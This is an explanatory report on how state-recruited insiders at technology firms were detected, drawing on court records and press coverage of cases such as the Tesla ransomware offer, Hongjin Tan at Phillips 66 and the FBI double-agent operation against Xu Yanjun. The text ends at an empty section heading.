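# How state-recruited insiders in technology firms were detected

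## What is a state-recruited insider, and what does it mean to say one was detected?

In security work, an insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, buildings or systems, usually an employee or a contractor. A state-recruited insider obtains material or access for a foreign state after its intelligence service, or someone acting for it, has approached them. The approach, or first contact, can look like ordinary business, such as an invitation to lecture or a consulting fee. A handler, who may be an intelligence officer or a go-between, then directs what the insider does. Technology firms hold chip designs, source code and customer data that foreign services want. AI companies also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

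Theft of this sort is hard to see because it looks like ordinary work. In *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) at CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal from American organisations for a foreign beneficiary. Where the researchers could establish the method, no insider had used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. In 17 of the 21 cases where they knew the access rights, the insider had an authorised account. There was no break-in to notice, so suspicion had to come from other sources.

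### Four kinds of insider

Ping Li, an IT worker in Florida, is a clear example of a state-recruited insider. He spent two decades at Verizon, the American telecoms company, before moving to Infosys, an Indian IT firm. According to The Record's *Former Verizon employee gets four-year sentence for sharing cyber secrets*, he had been passing data since at least 2012 to the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence collection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Sentenced* describes the ministry's use of "cooperative contacts" abroad, and Li was one of them. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 48 months in prison.

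A state-placed worker is already working for the state when the firm hires them, so no recruiter has to approach them. The familiar example is North Korea, whose programmers apply for remote jobs at Western firms under stolen or borrowed identities and send much of their pay to the government.

Sometimes a company that a state owns or steers recruits the insider by offering a job or a contract. American prosecutors pursued an allegation of this kind for fifteen years. They accused a group of related Chinese steel companies, which they described as state-controlled, of stealing DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, through former DuPont engineers. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported that the prosecutors dropped the case in July 2026, a few days into the trial, so the accusation against the companies remains unproven.

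A self-starting insider takes material on his own initiative, perhaps hoping that a foreign state or company will reward him. Collins and colleagues describe a product engineer at a carmaker who downloaded design specifications nearly two years before leaving and used them to look for work at competitors. He accepted a job with an electronics manufacturer abroad, and on his last night he copied thousands more documents, worth over $20 million, to an external drive.

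Real cases are much harder to classify, mainly because people outside the arrangement may not know who approached whom. Of the 29 cases, Collins and colleagues found six in which the foreign organisation made contact and supplied money or technical means, and eleven in which the insider made the offer. They could not tell in the other twelve. They grouped those twelve with the six as "externally influenced", but the evidence supports counting only the six, not all 18, as recruitments. The foreign organisations were also not necessarily states. A later CERT count, Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), found that outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0% of insiders, but that figure covers malicious insiders generally, including those with no foreign connection.

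People can also fit two descriptions at once. One pair of engineers in the CERT files stole from four employers and then founded a company with a foreign government's money. They appear to have started on their own and found a state sponsor later, but the case summary does not rule out that the sponsor came first. A court does not need to settle which came first if the evidence proves the offence either way, and headline writers have even less reason to settle it.

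Security specialists often deliberately group state-recruited insiders with other cases. *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), a paper from INSA, a trade association of the American intelligence sector, lists among its examples of the Chinese threat a Navy officer accused of trying to export inflatable boats, a professor who lied on grant applications, and two people accused of stealing from a Houston-area manufacturer for Chinese companies. This grouping does little harm to a firm that only wants to protect its files, since the same security measures work against all of them. The distinction matters much more for detection, because a defector can name a state-recruited insider from the file a foreign service kept on him. An engineer who has told nobody what he is doing has no such file, and no recruitment attempt to report.

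### What the charges mean

American prosecutors rely mostly on three charges, two of which come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets, the more general of the two, does not require the involvement of a foreign state. A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took such information for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and that he intended to injure the owner or knew he would. The maximum prison term is ten years.

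Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or person acting for one. The benefit may be strategic or reputational, and it does not have to occur. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to injure the owner, but they need approval from their superiors before bringing the charge. They no longer need that approval to charge theft of trade secrets.

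The difficulty usually lies in linking a foreign company to its government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, says the test is whether the company's activities are in practice "foreign government directed", even if the state owns a majority of it. It advises prosecutors who lack evidence of state sponsorship to bring the trade-secret charge instead. Even after a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, a judge threw out seven economic espionage counts in August 2026 but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

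Both offences cover attempts and conspiracies, which depend on what the defendant believed. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, prosecutors who charge an attempt must prove that the defendant reasonably believed the information was a trade secret, but not that it was one. Investigators can therefore build a case using harmless documents.

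The third charge is acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, under section 951. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FARA Related Statutes* defines an agent as someone who agrees to work in the United States under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or one of its officials. It is a crime to do so without first notifying the Attorney General, and the maximum sentence is again ten years. Prosecutors need not prove that the agent stole anything. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, noted that the provision is known as "espionage lite". FARA.us points out that journalists often confuse it with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a separate disclosure law.

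Section 951 also applies to people who never worked for the target. In November 2026 Miller, in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*, reported an indictment that includes an unproven charge of conspiring to break this law. The accused man was an outsider who allegedly watched employees of a defence technology firm in Palo Alto.

A conviction therefore does not reliably show what kind of insider someone was. Li's offence, conspiring to act as an agent, comes closest to a finding of state recruitment, because it requires direction or control by a government. Someone acting on his own initiative can commit economic espionage if he knows that a foreign government will benefit. A conviction for stealing trade secrets does not show whether a state recruited the person, and some people convicted of it may well have had handlers whose involvement prosecutors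 could not prove or preferred not to mention.

### Trigger, corroboration and detection lag

Detection begins with the first usable suspicion. The discovery channel is the route by which that suspicion reaches the company or the authorities. The trigger is the single fact that started the investigation, and corroboration is evidence that strengthened an existing suspicion. The detection lag is the time from the first theft or recruitment to the trigger.

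An invented case shows how easily the trigger for an investigation can be confused with the corroboration found later. In January a stranger offers an engineer at a chip company paid consulting work. The engineer copies his first files in March. In June $30,000 reaches his brother's bank account, and in September he buys a plane ticket to meet his client abroad. In November the company's software flags an upload of 2,000 design files to a private account. Security staff read the alert and call the FBI, whose agents then obtain the bank and airline records. The indictment lists the transfer, the ticket and the upload in date order, although investigators learned of the upload first. The alert was the trigger, eight months after the first theft and ten after the recruitment, and the transfer and the ticket are corroboration.

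Suppose instead that the bank had reported the June transfer as suspicious, and that the FBI had opened its inquiry that month and asked the company to watch the engineer quietly. The November alert would then only confirm what agents already suspected, and the lag from the first theft to detection would shrink to three months. The indictment could be worded identically, so a security manager who read it could wrongly credit the software with the detection.

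A warning sign can also go unused for months. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property inside the U.S* (Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009), an earlier CERT study of ten cases, describes a researcher who downloaded more than ten times as many documents as the next-heaviest user in the two months before he left. The downloads were in his employer's logs, but the employer looked into them only after he announced that he was joining a foreign competitor. In another of the ten cases, colleagues of a semiconductor engineer noticed him downloading files but told managers only after he had resigned. Both men stole for foreign companies, and the summaries do not show that a state recruited either of them.

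### The channels

The table divides the main discovery channels by who controls them.

| Channel | How the first suspicion arises | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported approach | An employee tells the company that someone has tried to recruit him | Company |
| Colleague's tip | A co-worker notices odd behaviour or missing material | Company |
| Data monitoring | Data-loss prevention software reports a suspicious transfer, staff review download logs, or someone opens a canary file, a decoy that no one has reason to touch | Company |
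| Personnel checks | Staff find something wrong at hiring, during foreign travel or on departure | Company |
| Double agent | A person whom the foreign service has approached or recruited secretly works with investigators | State |
| False-flag sting | Investigators pose as officers of the foreign service and see who responds | State |
| Border and money checks | Officers search luggage, or investigators follow travel and bank records | State |
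| Defectors and secret sources | Someone inside the foreign service, or surveillance of it, reveals a name | State |
| Allied tip | Another country's government passes on what it knows | State |

The powers in the last five rows belong to counterintelligence, the government work of finding and stopping foreign spies, or to the police and border agencies that help with it. The two groups supply each other with leads. A double-agent operation may begin when an employee reports an approach to his employer, and a bank, which is neither the victim nor part of the state, may be the first to report a strange payment.

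Some discoveries fit neither group because they came by luck, which a company cannot plan for. In one case from Spooner and colleagues, a person at a product demonstration recognised software that belonged to the presenter's former employer and told the authorities. In another, from Collins and colleagues, a manufacturer interviewed a job applicant and learned that one of its senior engineers had been selling its secrets to the applicant's former employer for more than five years. Again, neither summary establishes that a state recruited the insider.

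### What court papers reveal about the trigger

Most public knowledge of these cases comes from court documents, which differ in how much they reveal about the start of an inquiry. A criminal complaint usually rests on a sworn statement by an investigator, who has to persuade a judge that there is probable cause. The investigator may describe the inquiry from its beginning, but can leave out anything unnecessary for that purpose. Prosecutors draft an indictment, the formal charge from a grand jury, to cover the elements of the offence, which do not include how the FBI first heard of the defendant.

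Trial testimony is the best source, since defence lawyers can ask security staff and agents what they saw and when. But it is scarce because most federal defendants plead guilty, as Li did, so the witnesses never testify.

Press announcements give even less detail. When prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* gave dates for a year of uploads, a job offer from a Chinese start-up and a five-month stay in China. It also described a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance while he was abroad. All of these were allegations at the time, and the announcement did not show which of them had first drawn anyone's attention. Sometimes even the victim's name is missing. Court documents did not name Li's employers, and the public learned from press reports that they were Verizon and Infosys, according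 to 24 News HD's *US telecom employee gets four-year sentence over spying for China*.

Collins and colleagues built their dataset from court documents, Justice Department press releases and news stories, so it lacks whatever those sources left out. They counted the insiders' job titles, countries of birth and attempts at concealment, but gave no tally of how the victims discovered the thefts. In nine of the 29 cases, they could not establish whether the thefts took place during working hours. Any dataset like this also omits insiders who were never caught.

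Other gaps are deliberate. A judge can restrict what becomes public about the stolen trade secrets, because publishing them at trial would destroy their secrecy. The origin of a lead also needs protection. If prosecutors reveal that a name came from an official inside a foreign ministry, that official may be imprisoned or killed, and the foreign intelligence service will look for others like him. If they reveal that it came from an intercepted call, the service will change its phones. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 therefore allows a judge to approve an unclassified summary in place of classified documents that the defence would otherwise receive. An allied government may also share a tip on condition that it never appears in court.

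Investigators who start from a secret lead have good reason to find a second route to the same facts that they can describe openly. An agent who already knows which passenger he wants can arrange a customs search, and the case papers may then present that search as the start of the investigation. In an airport stop that Spooner and colleagues call random, customs officers found that a software engineer with a one-way ticket was carrying far more cash than she had declared, then searched her bags and found confidential documents from her employer. Their account gives no sign of a hidden tip, but an outside reader can't check whether the stop was random. Testimony from the officer who made it would be much stronger evidence of what prompted the stop than a line in a case summary.

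## How often do employees report an approach or a suspicious colleague?

Two of the channels that a company controls depend on someone choosing to make a report. The target of an approach can report the offer, or a colleague or outsider can report someone else. Nobody knows how often either happens, because a rate would also have to include people who received an offer or noticed something odd and kept quiet, and they rarely leave a record. The number of reports alone is hard to interpret. American contractors with security clearances must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees their security, but the total can rise because foreign services are making more approaches or because staff are more willing to report them.

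Court cases show how quickly a report led to an investigation and how much the company had lost by then, but not how often employees report an approach or a suspicious colleague.

### An offer at Tesla

The most detailed public account of an employee reporting an offer comes from Tesla's Gigafactory in Nevada in 2020. The recruiter, Egor Kriuchkov, was a Russian working for a criminal group. Prosecutors treated the plot as extortion and did not allege that a state was behind it. Kriuchkov said one member of the group was a hacker with a senior job at a Russian government bank, but even if that were true, it would not show that the government directed the group.

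This case is useful here because Kriuchkov's methods were close to those of an intelligence service. The account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn statement by an FBI agent who normally investigated foreign spying. Kriuchkov had known the employee since 2016. He contacted the employee again over WhatsApp on 16 July 2020, flew to the United States on 28 July and drove to Nevada. For the first few days of August, he went on outings with the employee and two of the employee's associates, including a trip to Lake Tahoe. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling, and tried to stay out of photographs.

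On 3 August the two men drank in a bar near Reno until last call. Kriuchkov stacked their phones and put them at arm's length. He said his group ran "special projects" and would pay $500,000 if the employee put malicious software into Tesla's network. A flood of internet traffic would keep the company's security staff busy while the software copied data, and the group would threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. He told the employee to think it over for a few days and tell nobody.

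The employee told Tesla's security office, and Tesla told the FBI. On 7 August, four days after the offer, agents watched as he met Kriuchkov in a parked car at a petrol station. He had agreed to let them record the conversation. The employee asked for $1 million, with $50,000 in advance, and the two men negotiated the terms over four more meetings monitored by the FBI. The group accepted the $1 million, refused to pay anything in advance, then offered about $10,000 in Bitcoin. When Kriuchkov tried to set up an account on the employee's phone to receive the Bitcoin, the employee stopped him, on the FBI's instructions, so that agents could set it up and have access to it.

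On 21 August Kriuchkov said the job was delayed because the group was still finishing another one. He handed over a phone and told the employee to keep it in airplane mode until an associate sent him a smiley face. He planned to leave Reno the next day. The FBI arrested him, and he later admitted conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Court papers referred only to "Victim Company A", but Elon Musk confirmed on Twitter that it was Tesla, according to ITPro's *Tesla was the target of "serious" ransomware attack*.

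Tesla lost no data. The group had not yet written the software, which it expected to take ten to twelve days and to require the employee's knowledge of the network. A senior manager told the FBI that the company had spent more than $5,000 dealing with the threat. That figure is probably a minimum, because the offence requires a loss of at least $5,000, and the real cost may have been much higher. By comparison, the group was hoping for a ransom of $4 million.

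The case depended very little on government powers until the employee reported the offer. He had never been an FBI informant before and did not ask for payment. The agent attributed the employee's cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer. These are one man's reasons, recorded by an investigator who needed a judge to trust him, so they are weak evidence of what would motivate other people.

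### Buyers at Pittsburgh Corning

Eight years earlier, an employee of Pittsburgh Corning, which makes glass insulation at a plant in Sedalia, Missouri, helped the FBI catch two men trying to buy the company's secrets. The main buyer, Ji Li Huang, ran a private Chinese business that made promotional products, and the other, Xiao Guang Qi, was his employee. Neither was proven to be a state agent.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Sedalia Plant* (2012) summarises the FBI's account, in which the company received a request for a tour of the plant on 7 June 2012 and refused it. A week later, Huang and two others met a plant employee, who talked about the general manufacturing process but disclosed nothing confidential. On 18 and 19 June, another employee reported that Huang and a companion were trespassing at the plant. They had allegedly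 filmed or photographed it on a phone and asked staff detailed questions about the product.

On 22 July the local newspaper ran an advertisement for "technical talent" with experience at the company to lead a project to build a similar factory in Asia. A source working with the FBI answered it and pretended to be willing to sell documents. In a monitored call, he warned one of the plotters that he could go to jail if anyone found out. The plotter still agreed to pay him $100,000. Huang and Qi met the source on 1 September, returned the next day with a bag of cash, and looked over papers that he presented as stolen secrets. Agents arrested them at their hotel shortly afterwards.

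The source was an employee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Business Owner, Employee Plead Guilty, Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets*. A judge sentenced Huang to 18 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, and put the loss Huang had intended to cause at more than $7 million.

This case may not be comparable to Tesla's, because neither announcement establishes that the employee had reported an offer before he began working with the FBI. The earliest report either one mentions is the other employee's complaint about trespassers. That complaint is the most likely reason the FBI became involved, but the announcements do not say when its involvement began. Huang's group was also unusually easy to notice because it asked for a factory tour, trespassed twice and then advertised in the local paper, which a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to do.

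### The people who accept

The argument for relying on reported approaches is that they can expose recruitment earlier than any other channel. If the target refuses and reports the offer at once, the detection lag is close to zero and nothing has left the company. The main expenses are then a security office and some training.

People who accept an offer do not report it. Kriuchkov told the employee that his group had run several successful projects, each with an insider who installed the software. He said the oldest dated back three and a half years and that its insider still worked for the same company. He was trying to calm a nervous recruit, so he had good reason to exaggerate. But if he was telling the truth, one company had employed a recruited insider for years, apparently without knowing it, and a policy of reporting approaches had not helped.

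Research based on thefts has the opposite gap. The six insiders in the CERT study whom a foreign organisation had approached all went on to steal, but the study included only people who stole. It would have left out an employee who refused the offer and reported it, as Tesla's did. Comparing the six with the Tesla case therefore doesn't show how many people accept.

A competent intelligence service will also try to avoid people who might report it. The U.S. Department of Justice accused a U.S. Army reservist of gathering background information on eight people, some of them engineers and scientists at defence contractors, for a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to recruit them. An officer with such information can skip people who look loyal or cautious and approach someone with debts or a grievance. The people who receive offers are then more likely to accept than a typical employee,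 so asking randomly chosen staff whether they would report an offer may overstate how often real offers are reported.

An employee who has accepted an approach can also use his position to protect the operation. The same department alleged that Chinese state security officers in Jiangsu province co-opted at least two employees of a company they were hacking, and that the employees infected the company's network and warned the officers when law enforcement seemed to be investigating. The charges are not proof, but if they are accurate, a colleague's report, shared too widely, could have reached the people it was meant to expose.

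An honest employee's report can still help find dishonest employees elsewhere. Kriuchkov named some of the companies his group had already targeted, and repeated the list while the FBI was recording. Before a call with one of his associates, he asked the employee not to mention that he had named them. The complaint omits the companies' names and does not reveal whether agents identified any of the insiders, but the employee's report gave the FBI leads that those insiders had no reason to provide. Such leads may be the best answer to the objection, although they depend on a careless recruiter and on investigators with time to follow up.

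### Tan's dinner and DuPont's tip

Colleagues can, in principle, catch someone who has accepted an offer. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Jails Chinese Scientist for Stealing $1bn of Trade Secrets* credited "vigilant coworkers" with catching Hongjin Tan, a battery researcher at the oil company Phillips 66 in Oklahoma. The order of events in the FBI agent's sworn statement, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Hongjin Tan*, gives the coworkers less credit.

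On the morning of 12 December 2018, Tan told his supervisor that he was resigning and going back to China to be with his ageing parents. He said he had no job offer yet but was negotiating with a few battery companies there. Phillips 66 cut off his access, reviewed his computer activity and found that he had opened hundreds of files, including some about a product that had earned the company an estimated $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion. He had also copied restricted files to a personal thumb drive. His supervisor confirmed that he did not need them for his work.

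Another supervisor asked Tan whether he still had any company material, and the company escorted him out. That afternoon Tan admitted by text that he had a "memory disk" containing lab data and reports. He brought the drive back at about 5:15 p.m., and the company called the FBI shortly after noon the next day.

Tan had dinner with a former colleague that same day. He told the colleague that he had interviewed with a Chinese company in September and had been in constant contact with it since graduate school. The colleague reported this to Phillips 66 on 14 December, a day after the company had called the FBI. The review that followed Tan's resignation had prompted that call, but the colleague's report was useful corroboration because it cast doubt on what Tan had told his supervisor. On 19 December FBI analysts found a job agreement from the Chinese company on his work laptop, with a signature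 dated 17 October.

Phillips 66 acted before Tan's planned departure for China on 27 December. He copied the files on 11 December, the day before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Worth $1 Billion*. He deleted five documents from the thumb drive before returning it, but agents found the same five on a hard drive at his home. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret offences and was sentenced to 24 months in prison. A senior official called the case another instance of China's attempts to steal American technology, but the public evidence does not show that a state had recruited him.

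A colleague who had heard about the interview in September could have warned the company before Tan copied those files. Not reporting it was understandable, because looking for another job is legal and common, and most people would think it disloyal to tell a manager. Tan's remark about the interview seemed much more suspicious after the company had escorted him out of the building.

The DuPont case, by contrast, began with an anonymous tip to the company in 2010, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft Offers Lessons*. The tip named Walter Liew, a California engineer, as the man selling DuPont's titanium dioxide secrets to a Chinese company. DuPont went to the FBI, which opened an investigation in March 2011, as Courthouse News reported, and the company sued Liew the following month. It still did not know how the secrets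 had left its plants, according to Fox Business' *DuPont says paint secrets stolen, sold to China*.

The tip had therefore identified the seller before the company could find the leak. According to the indictment summarised in Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, Liew had been signing contracts with Pangang, a group of Chinese state-owned companies, since 1998, and these were eventually worth about $28 million. On those dates, the tip came about twelve years after the first contracts. By then, the companies had allegedly used the stolen information to design production lines.

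Liew was an outsider who, prosecutors said, recruited DuPont employees to take the material. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in 2012 that he and several others, including Robert Maegerle and Tze Chao, had sold DuPont's secrets to Pangang. Two of the people charged were former DuPont employees, one of whom pleaded guilty that March. Whoever sent the tip had noticed the buyer's contracts, and DuPont then had to trace the leak back towards its own staff. A company also cannot question an anonymous informant about what he saw or why he is reporting it, so some delay in checking the claim is understandable.

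A court convicted Liew under the Economic Espionage Act in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. In July 2026, prosecutors dropped the case against the Pangang companies with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same charges again. They gave no reason. They had disclosed FBI interview notes late, after stating that none existed. However, David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), cautioned against assuming that the late disclosure caused the dismissal. The companies' part remains unproven, but that does not affect the tip's value in exposing Liew.

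### Why colleagues keep quiet

Reporting a stranger is much easier than reporting a colleague. Scott Stewart, an analyst at the private intelligence firm Stratfor, gives an example in ASIS International's *How to Hack a Human*. One evening Samuel Straface, the chief executive of Medrobotics, a medical technology company in Massachusetts, found a man he did not recognise in a secure conference room with what looked like three laptops. The man said he was there to meet the European sales director, who had been abroad for three weeks. He then said he was meeting the head of intellectual property, who had no such meeting, and finally Straface himself. Straface called the police. Prosecutors charged the man, Dong Liu, who was not an insider, with attempted theft of trade secrets, though a charge is not a finding of guilt.

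Straface was dealing with a stranger who gave a false story, and he had the authority to act. An employee who sees a friend copying files has no such clear sign of wrongdoing and no such authority. The friend may be working late to meet a deadline, and an accusation could get him fired and turn the whole team against the accuser. That may be why the semiconductor engineer's colleagues in the earlier CERT study waited to report him until he had resigned, when his downloads had begun to look like preparation for leaving and there was less of a working relationship to damage.

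A trained recruit will give colleagues even less to notice. Stratfor argued in 2018 that intelligence officers prefer an insider who stays in his job for years to one who takes everything at once, and that they coach him to gather material gradually. Tan, by contrast, copied hundreds of files the day before he resigned. If Stratfor is right, co-workers are more likely to catch a clumsy thief than a state-recruited insider with a competent handler. The firm was offering its professional judgement, however, and gave no figures for how often colleagues had caught either.

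Training may help at the earlier stage, while a recruiter is still befriending an employee. Stewart observes that many companies teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails but very few teach them to recognise a traditional espionage approach. Most people would have taken Kriuchkov's generosity at Lake Tahoe for good manners, and the employee had little to report until the conversation in the bar. By then the employee had invited Kriuchkov to visit, introduced him to acquaintances and let him pay for their trips. If an employer punished staff for any of that, the next employee who was approached would have good reason to refuse the money but not report the offer.

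## How do double-agent operations and stings expose insiders?

The Tesla employee who let the FBI record his meetings with Kriuchkov was a double agent. Investigators can also use someone who has already accepted a foreign service's offer, if they can persuade him to keep dealing with his handler under their direction. The handler then reveals what he wants, how he pays and where he is willing to meet.

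In a false-flag sting, an undercover officer poses as a foreign spy. This needs no cooperating insider, but it tests only one person. An insider often knows only his handler, but a double agent can lead investigators to that handler, who may know dozens of other recruits.

### The engineer at GE Aviation

The best-documented double-agent operation at a technology company began with a LinkedIn message in March 2017. According to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), an official at a Chinese aeronautics university in Nanjing invited an engineer at GE Aviation, the American jet-engine maker, to give a talk. The engineer worked on lightweight composite materials for fan blades. He copied five export-controlled training files to his own laptop, gave the talk and came home with $3,500. In Nanjing he also met Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the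 Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, who introduced himself as Qu Hui.

The engineer had not told GE about the invitation. He knew the company would refuse permission, according to The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023). His co-workers thought he was going to a family wedding.

Nobody has revealed publicly how the FBI learned of the trip. Prosecutors, the FBI and GE declined to discuss it with the Cincinnati television station WCPO for *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*, and the FBI later refused to tell The New York Times. In SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), a podcast interview with the FBI agent Bradley Hull, the host said that American officials had found the engineer carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way back. A border search may have started the inquiry,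 but she did not say so, and officers may have searched him because they already knew where he had been. A secret source or surveillance of the Chinese accounts would fit the known facts equally well. GE's own security staff could also have noticed something, though none of these reports mentions it.

The dates at least limit how long detection could have taken. *Criminal Complaint* (McKay, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement in a related case, dates the search of an email account that Xu used to 16 October 2017, less than five months after the engineer copied the files. A judge must find probable cause before approving such a search, so the FBI had good grounds for suspicion by then.

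On 1 November GE told the engineer and others in his group to hand in their removable disks, and later their laptops, for a computer security review. Around noon, company security officers asked him about China. He said he had gone for a college reunion and spent his time with friends and family. Two FBI agents who were already in the building then asked the same questions and got the same answers, until Hull confronted him with evidence that he had visited the university. Hull also told him that lying to a federal agent was a crime, while other agents were searching his home.

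A few hours into an interview that lasted nearly eight, Hull offered not to recommend charges if the engineer helped the FBI pursue the people who had targeted him. The engineer agreed, and prosecutors never charged him, on condition that he not work in aviation again.

### Drawing Xu to Belgium

For the next five months, the engineer kept in touch with his Chinese contacts under FBI direction. His first task was to get past the university official and reach Xu. He offered to give another talk around Chinese New Year, a date Hull had chosen because the university would be empty, and the official passed him on to Xu. Hull told SpyCast that agents wrote branching scripts in English and Mandarin so the engineer could reply late at night without an agent beside him. By then the agents had also read Xu's diary and knew that he was feuding with his boss, so the engineer complained about a difficult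 boss too.

GE supplied the documents used as bait. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about the design of the casing around an engine's fan blades. The engineer sent him what looked like a GE design review, which the company had altered to contain nothing of real value. Xu replied with a list of other information he wanted. In February he asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and the engineer sent a version without anything GE considered sensitive. GE's experts approved every document and message in advance, according to WCPO. The company had put the engineer on unpaid leave right after the FBI interview, so the operation depended on Xu believing that the engineer still worked there.

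Xu wanted to meet in Amsterdam, take the laptop away for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI chose Belgium instead because the Belgian government had agreed to help and Belgian law on economic espionage was close to American law, which would make extradition easier. The engineer told Xu that he could not get away because his boss was holding an Easter lunch in Brussels. Xu swore at him and complained about not having permission to go to Belgium, but went. On 1 April 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague near the café the two had come to inspect.

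Xu had brought envelopes containing $7,000, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. The Sixth Circuit found ample evidence that he had tried to steal trade secrets. His lawyers had argued at trial that he only wanted an academic exchange, but that was hard to reconcile with the money, the storage devices and his requests for GE's files. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner swap after President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024.

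GE seems to have lost little. A university employee had plugged a USB drive into the engineer's laptop while all five files were on it, but GE described the impact as "minimal". The much larger figures in the case are estimates of what could have been lost. The trial judge put the loss Xu intended at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1% of GE's engine business for one year. Hull recalled that GE had put a value of $1.42 billion on the contents of the laptop Xu was expecting.

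### What Xu's accounts and phones contained

Xu had used one of his email addresses as his Apple ID, and his iPhone had been backing up to iCloud for years. The FBI searched that account on 8 December 2017. Hull remembered more than five terabytes of data, including a personnel form from the ministry that gave Xu's real position and a calendar he used as a diary, where he recorded whom he met and how much he paid them. Investigators eventually identified more than 2,000 contacts across his devices, but some were just people he knew in the Chinese aviation industry, so the total is a poor measure of how many insiders he had recruited.

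Some of the messages identified employees of other companies. Xu and a colleague had paid Arthur Gau, who worked for Honeywell in Phoenix, $5,000 to give a presentation in Nanjing. Gau later pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a licence. Xu had also exchanged messages with Tian Xi, an engineer at a Jiangsu factory belonging to Safran, the French engine maker. Prosecutors say Tian put malicious software on a visiting colleague's laptop, and in January 2014 he texted Xu, "The horse is planted." The charges against Tian were still pending in 2023. If the iCloud search exposed him, it did so almost four years after that text.

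A Boeing IT specialist who appears in the messages stopped replying when he realised that Xu was not interested in his actual expertise, and he later testified at Xu's trial. As his case shows, someone named in a handler's phone may have turned the handler down.

According to McKay's dates, the FBI searched Xu's email first, then questioned the engineer, and searched Xu's iCloud account five weeks later, before the engineer had sent any altered documents. The SpyCast conversation could leave listeners thinking that agents found the engineer through the iCloud account, but that search came after they had questioned him. A search warrant therefore exposed the wider network, while the double agent helped the FBI catch Xu and obtain proof of what he intended and the phones he was carrying. The phones held more material about his intelligence work and photographs of the engineer's family. Someone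 wiped a fourth phone remotely shortly after the arrest, before agents could read it.

### Ji Chaoqun

Xu's messages also led the FBI to Ji Chaoqun, the Army reservist who collected background information on engineers and scientists. A foreign service had recruited Ji, but he was not an insider at a technology firm, so his case is useful mainly for how the sting worked. According to the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (2024), a ministry officer met him at a Chinese career fair in January 2013, a few months before he moved to Chicago to study. In 2015 Xu asked him to buy reports on eight people from American background-check websites. Ji emailed them under the subject line "Midterm test questions".

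The iCloud account contained about 36 messages between the two men. In March 2018 agents obtained a warrant for Ji's email and found the reports. His card statements showed that he had paid for them, and travel records matched his meetings with Xu in China. By the time the FBI sent anyone to meet Ji, it had therefore identified him, his handler and the work he had done.

On 25 April, just over three weeks after Xu's arrest, an undercover agent told Ji that Xu's superior had sent him. The arrest gave Ji a reason to discuss anything that might expose him. He hesitated, then went with the agent to a nearby hotel, and the agent recorded that meeting and two more. Ji said he had understood that the officers belonged to a "confidential unit", and that they had paid him about $1,000 for reports that cost him roughly $700. He also said he planned to gain citizenship quickly through army service,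 then look for a job with top-secret clearance at the CIA, the FBI or NASA.

The sting mainly provided evidence of what Ji knew. Xu had first introduced himself to Ji as a professor, so the emails and payments alone might have had an innocent explanation. A jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army, but acquitted him on two counts of wire fraud, according to Attorney at Law Magazine. He received an eight-year sentence.

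According to the public record, investigators took nearly five years from the career fair to find Ji. The Army had a chance to catch him sooner, when an officer interviewed him for a background check on 6 December 2017, two days before the FBI searched Xu's iCloud account. Ji concealed his contacts with the ministry and signed a sworn statement that his answers were true.

### Gregory Justice

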